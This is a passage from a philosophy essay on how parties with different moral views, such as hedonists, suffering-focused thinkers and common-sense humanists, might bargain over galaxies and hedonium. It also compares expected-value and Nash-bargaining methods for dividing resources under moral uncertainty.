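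The parties could also share the same resources. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, hedonists and people who value wisdom create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Pearce's civilisation on gradients of bliss is a natural candidate for such a society. Sharing beats an even split for both sides only if each gets more than half of the value it could have produced with all the resources. If hedonium yields 1,000 units of pleasure per unit of energy, as in the earlier example, hedonists would reject the shared society unless it yielded more than 500 per unit of energy. They could accept it if intense pleasure needs most of the same machinery as thought, which it might.

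### Where trade fails

Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about trade between people who don't discount the future and whose views are linear in resources, meaning that twice as many galaxies are always twice as good. If hedonists want every galaxy full of bliss and another group wants every galaxy full of scientific discovery, neither has anything it can give up with little loss, because each galaxy that one side gains is a full loss to the other.

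People with similar values may gain the least from trading with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two believers who both care about worship but disagree about which god deserves it. Either could trade more profitably with an environmentalist. Hedonists could have the same trouble. Two classical utilitarians might disagree about which kind of brain produces pleasure most efficiently, or about which experience is best, and each might see the other's hedonium as almost worthless.

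Linear views are rare today, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect wealth to make them more common, and not only among altruists. Someone who already has everything else might want to collect galaxies or fill them with shrines to herself. Their rough guess is that, when the bargaining takes place, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would make up about one in 100 of the people with roughly linear preferences. Classical utilitarians would presumably be only some of those altruists, so they could end up with far less than the billions of galaxies in Bostrom's proposal.

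A majority could also forbid what a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with bans on MDMA and psychedelics, drugs that most people don't especially want but a few value highly. Hedonium would be an obvious target for a ban if voters found it repellent. Pearce expects them to be indifferent to it.

Threats, such as a rival's threat to make dolorium, are a more serious danger. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that carrying out even a few threats could ruin a future full of good trades. If these threats use up 1 per cent of all resources and bad outcomes count the same as good ones, the value of the future falls from 100 to 99 − 1 = 98. If bad outcomes count 100 times as much, it falls to 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

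People with good values may be unwilling to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do, even if nobody made any dolorium. Laws against blackmail might help. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that existing laws forbid many threats without excluding every one that destroys value, and that it may be hard to define objectively which threats do. They admit that they have not studied the problem in depth. Since such threats would make the future much worse according to most of the moral views they consider, they recommend trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires sacrifices.

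In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call trade and compromise the most likely way to get close to the best possible future. Even so, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average be only 5 to 10 per cent as good as it could be. He adds the "big caveat" that he is leaving aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

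That is a large omission for anyone who prioritizes preventing suffering. In the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asked why the essays assume that the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore.

Moorhouse also described people who could be satisfied with very little. They need only their own "neck of the woods" to be as they want it, provided the rest of the universe contains nothing they find morally repugnant. He thinks this view may be harder to defend than it looks, but not hopeless. It fits Pearce's islanders well, except that some of them might find a universe of hedonium repugnant in itself. Moorhouse also sees a possible conflict between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who hope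 for successors with very different values. He thinks the two groups might trade, but could disagree profoundly about what should come next.

### What suffering-focused parties would ask for

A tranquilist has no use for a galaxy, because she thinks an empty one is already as good as it can be. She could trade her whole share for promises about how others use theirs. She would presumably ask for a ban on dolorium, and for proof that a sample of hedonium feels good before anyone copies it across a galaxy. She might also ask for construction by robots that cannot suffer, and for regular inspections to catch errors.

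Other parties should find most of these requests easy to accept. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humanity can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives, and that avoiding such misery matters on many moral views. They would therefore include limits on the highly efficient production of suffering in any consensus policy, even if this required some sacrifice from humans. Classical utilitarians would also benefit, since they too would consider it a disaster if a galaxy were turned into dolorium by mistake. They would object only if they expected the inspections to sacrifice more pleasure than they saved.

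The preserve might be harder to agree on. Bostrom wants animals to thrive there, but wild animals suffer, so suffering-focused parties would probably insist on something like Pearce's gene drives. A few inhabitants might want to keep grief and hardship because they value tragedy or struggle. A reader of *Superintelligence 24* concluded that some moral systems cannot coexist even in different galaxies. If a group that believes in noble struggle lives in a way that produces more suffering than happiness, a negative utilitarian will object however far away the group is.

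The same reader considered a rule under which one person's objection to another's suffering would count only if the sufferer objected too. This would protect anyone who wanted their pain to stop but leave willing strugglers alone. If the rule covered every kind of experience, it would also protect hedonium from people who find it repellent, since hedonium presumably wouldn't object to its own state. It would not protect a mind in agony that was too simple to object, unless its pain counted as an objection.

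Some suffering-focused thinkers would still oppose settling space under any agreement. Even with excellent safeguards, if only one galaxy in a billion went wrong, about four of the four billion within reach would become places of terrible suffering. A lexical negative utilitarian would find that unacceptable unless the settlers were likely to prevent more suffering than they caused.

But even she may have a reason to bargain. If other people will settle space whatever she does, refusing to take part leaves her with no safeguards, whereas a deal could reduce the number of ruined galaxies from 400 to four. She can sign it and still believe that nobody should settle space.

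### Keeping the agreement

Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar compromise between humans and digital minds that get much more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. If the digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of everything and humans 0.01 per cent, a total utilitarian gets about 99.99 per cent of what she wants. Humans might get more than 90 per cent of what they want, because digital minds would make the economy much richer. They think the harder task is to stop either side from later overriding the other's interests.

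They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. Hedonium could not do this, since it need not think, so the Milky Way's safety would depend on the machines that maintained the hedonium. If their only goal were to maximise pleasure, they would eventually convert the preserve into hedonium too, because that would increase total pleasure, even if only by a billionth. To prevent this, their designers would have to build respect for the preserve into the machines' goal from the beginning.

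Any restrictions on the other side must also be fair. Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans in a similar position. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they had, so similar limits on digital minds would not simply be prejudice. A rule against converting someone else's galaxy seems to pass this test, because we already accept a similar rule for houses and land.

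### Dividing the galaxies when one person is unsure

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a similar choice but has no one to bargain with. She could give each theory a probability and choose the action with the highest expected value. If she counts each being in Häggström's example as one unit of value, a 1 per cent chance that classical utilitarianism is true makes hedonium in the Milky Way worth 0.01 × 10^45, or 10^43. The preserve is worth at most 10^24. She should therefore convert our galaxy even though she is 99 per cent sure that this would be wrong, and preserve it only if her probability for classical utilitarianism is below about one in 10^21.

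Under this method, the theory with the largest stakes determines the choice. Even a tiny probability that lexical negative utilitarianism is true could therefore outweigh the value of all the hedonium and rule out settling space. Classical utilitarians might then find the method less appealing than they first thought.

One alternative is to score the future under every theory on the same scale, from 0 if it contains nothing of value to 1 if it is the best achievable, as judged by that theory. Let N be the number of reachable galaxies and n the number reserved for humans. The division's score under classical utilitarianism is then 1 − n/N. For a common-sense view on which a single galaxy is nearly enough, we can use n/(n + 1/9), a formula invented for illustration, which gives 0.9 for one galaxy and 0.99 for eleven.

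She could also give each theory a share of the galaxies equal to its probability, or imagine delegates for each theory bargaining over the division. The Nash bargaining rule, a standard method, raises each theory's score to the power of that theory's probability, then picks the division that gives the highest product. Its use here assumes that both theories would score 0 without a deal. With N = 10^11, the four methods give very different results.

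| Method | Galaxies for humans if the common-sense view has a 1% chance | The same at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value, counting beings | 0 | 0 |
| Highest expected value, scoring each theory from 0 to 1 | About 10,600 | About 105,000 |
| Shares in proportion to probability | 1 billion | 50 billion |
| Nash bargaining | About 10,600 | About 105,000 |

In the second and fourth rows, people receive thousands of galaxies instead of Bostrom's one, because the utilitarian side loses so little with each extra galaxy. At 50 per cent, each side loses only about a millionth of what it wants. Proportional shares are much less efficient, since they give the common-sense side billions of galaxies that it hardly needs and the hedonists would gladly use.

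The common scale also explains why Bostrom and Häggström disagree. Once 1 stands for a universe of hedonium, losing the Milky Way lowers classical utilitarianism's score by only 10^-11, so the fraction matters after all. Häggström could fairly object that this ignores the stakes the theory implies. For a classical utilitarian, a universe with ten times as much pleasure is ten times as good, yet the scale gives both universes a 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as an open problem whether the vast ideal future of an unbounded theory should count for much more than the modest ideal of a bounded one.

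Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if one believes that using everything for happier digital minds would probably be better. Their advice is meant for people with doubts. A classical utilitarian with no doubts would give the common-sense view a probability of zero, so she would reserve no galaxies for humans under any of the four methods. People who wanted to keep the Milky Way would need enough power to make her bargain with them.
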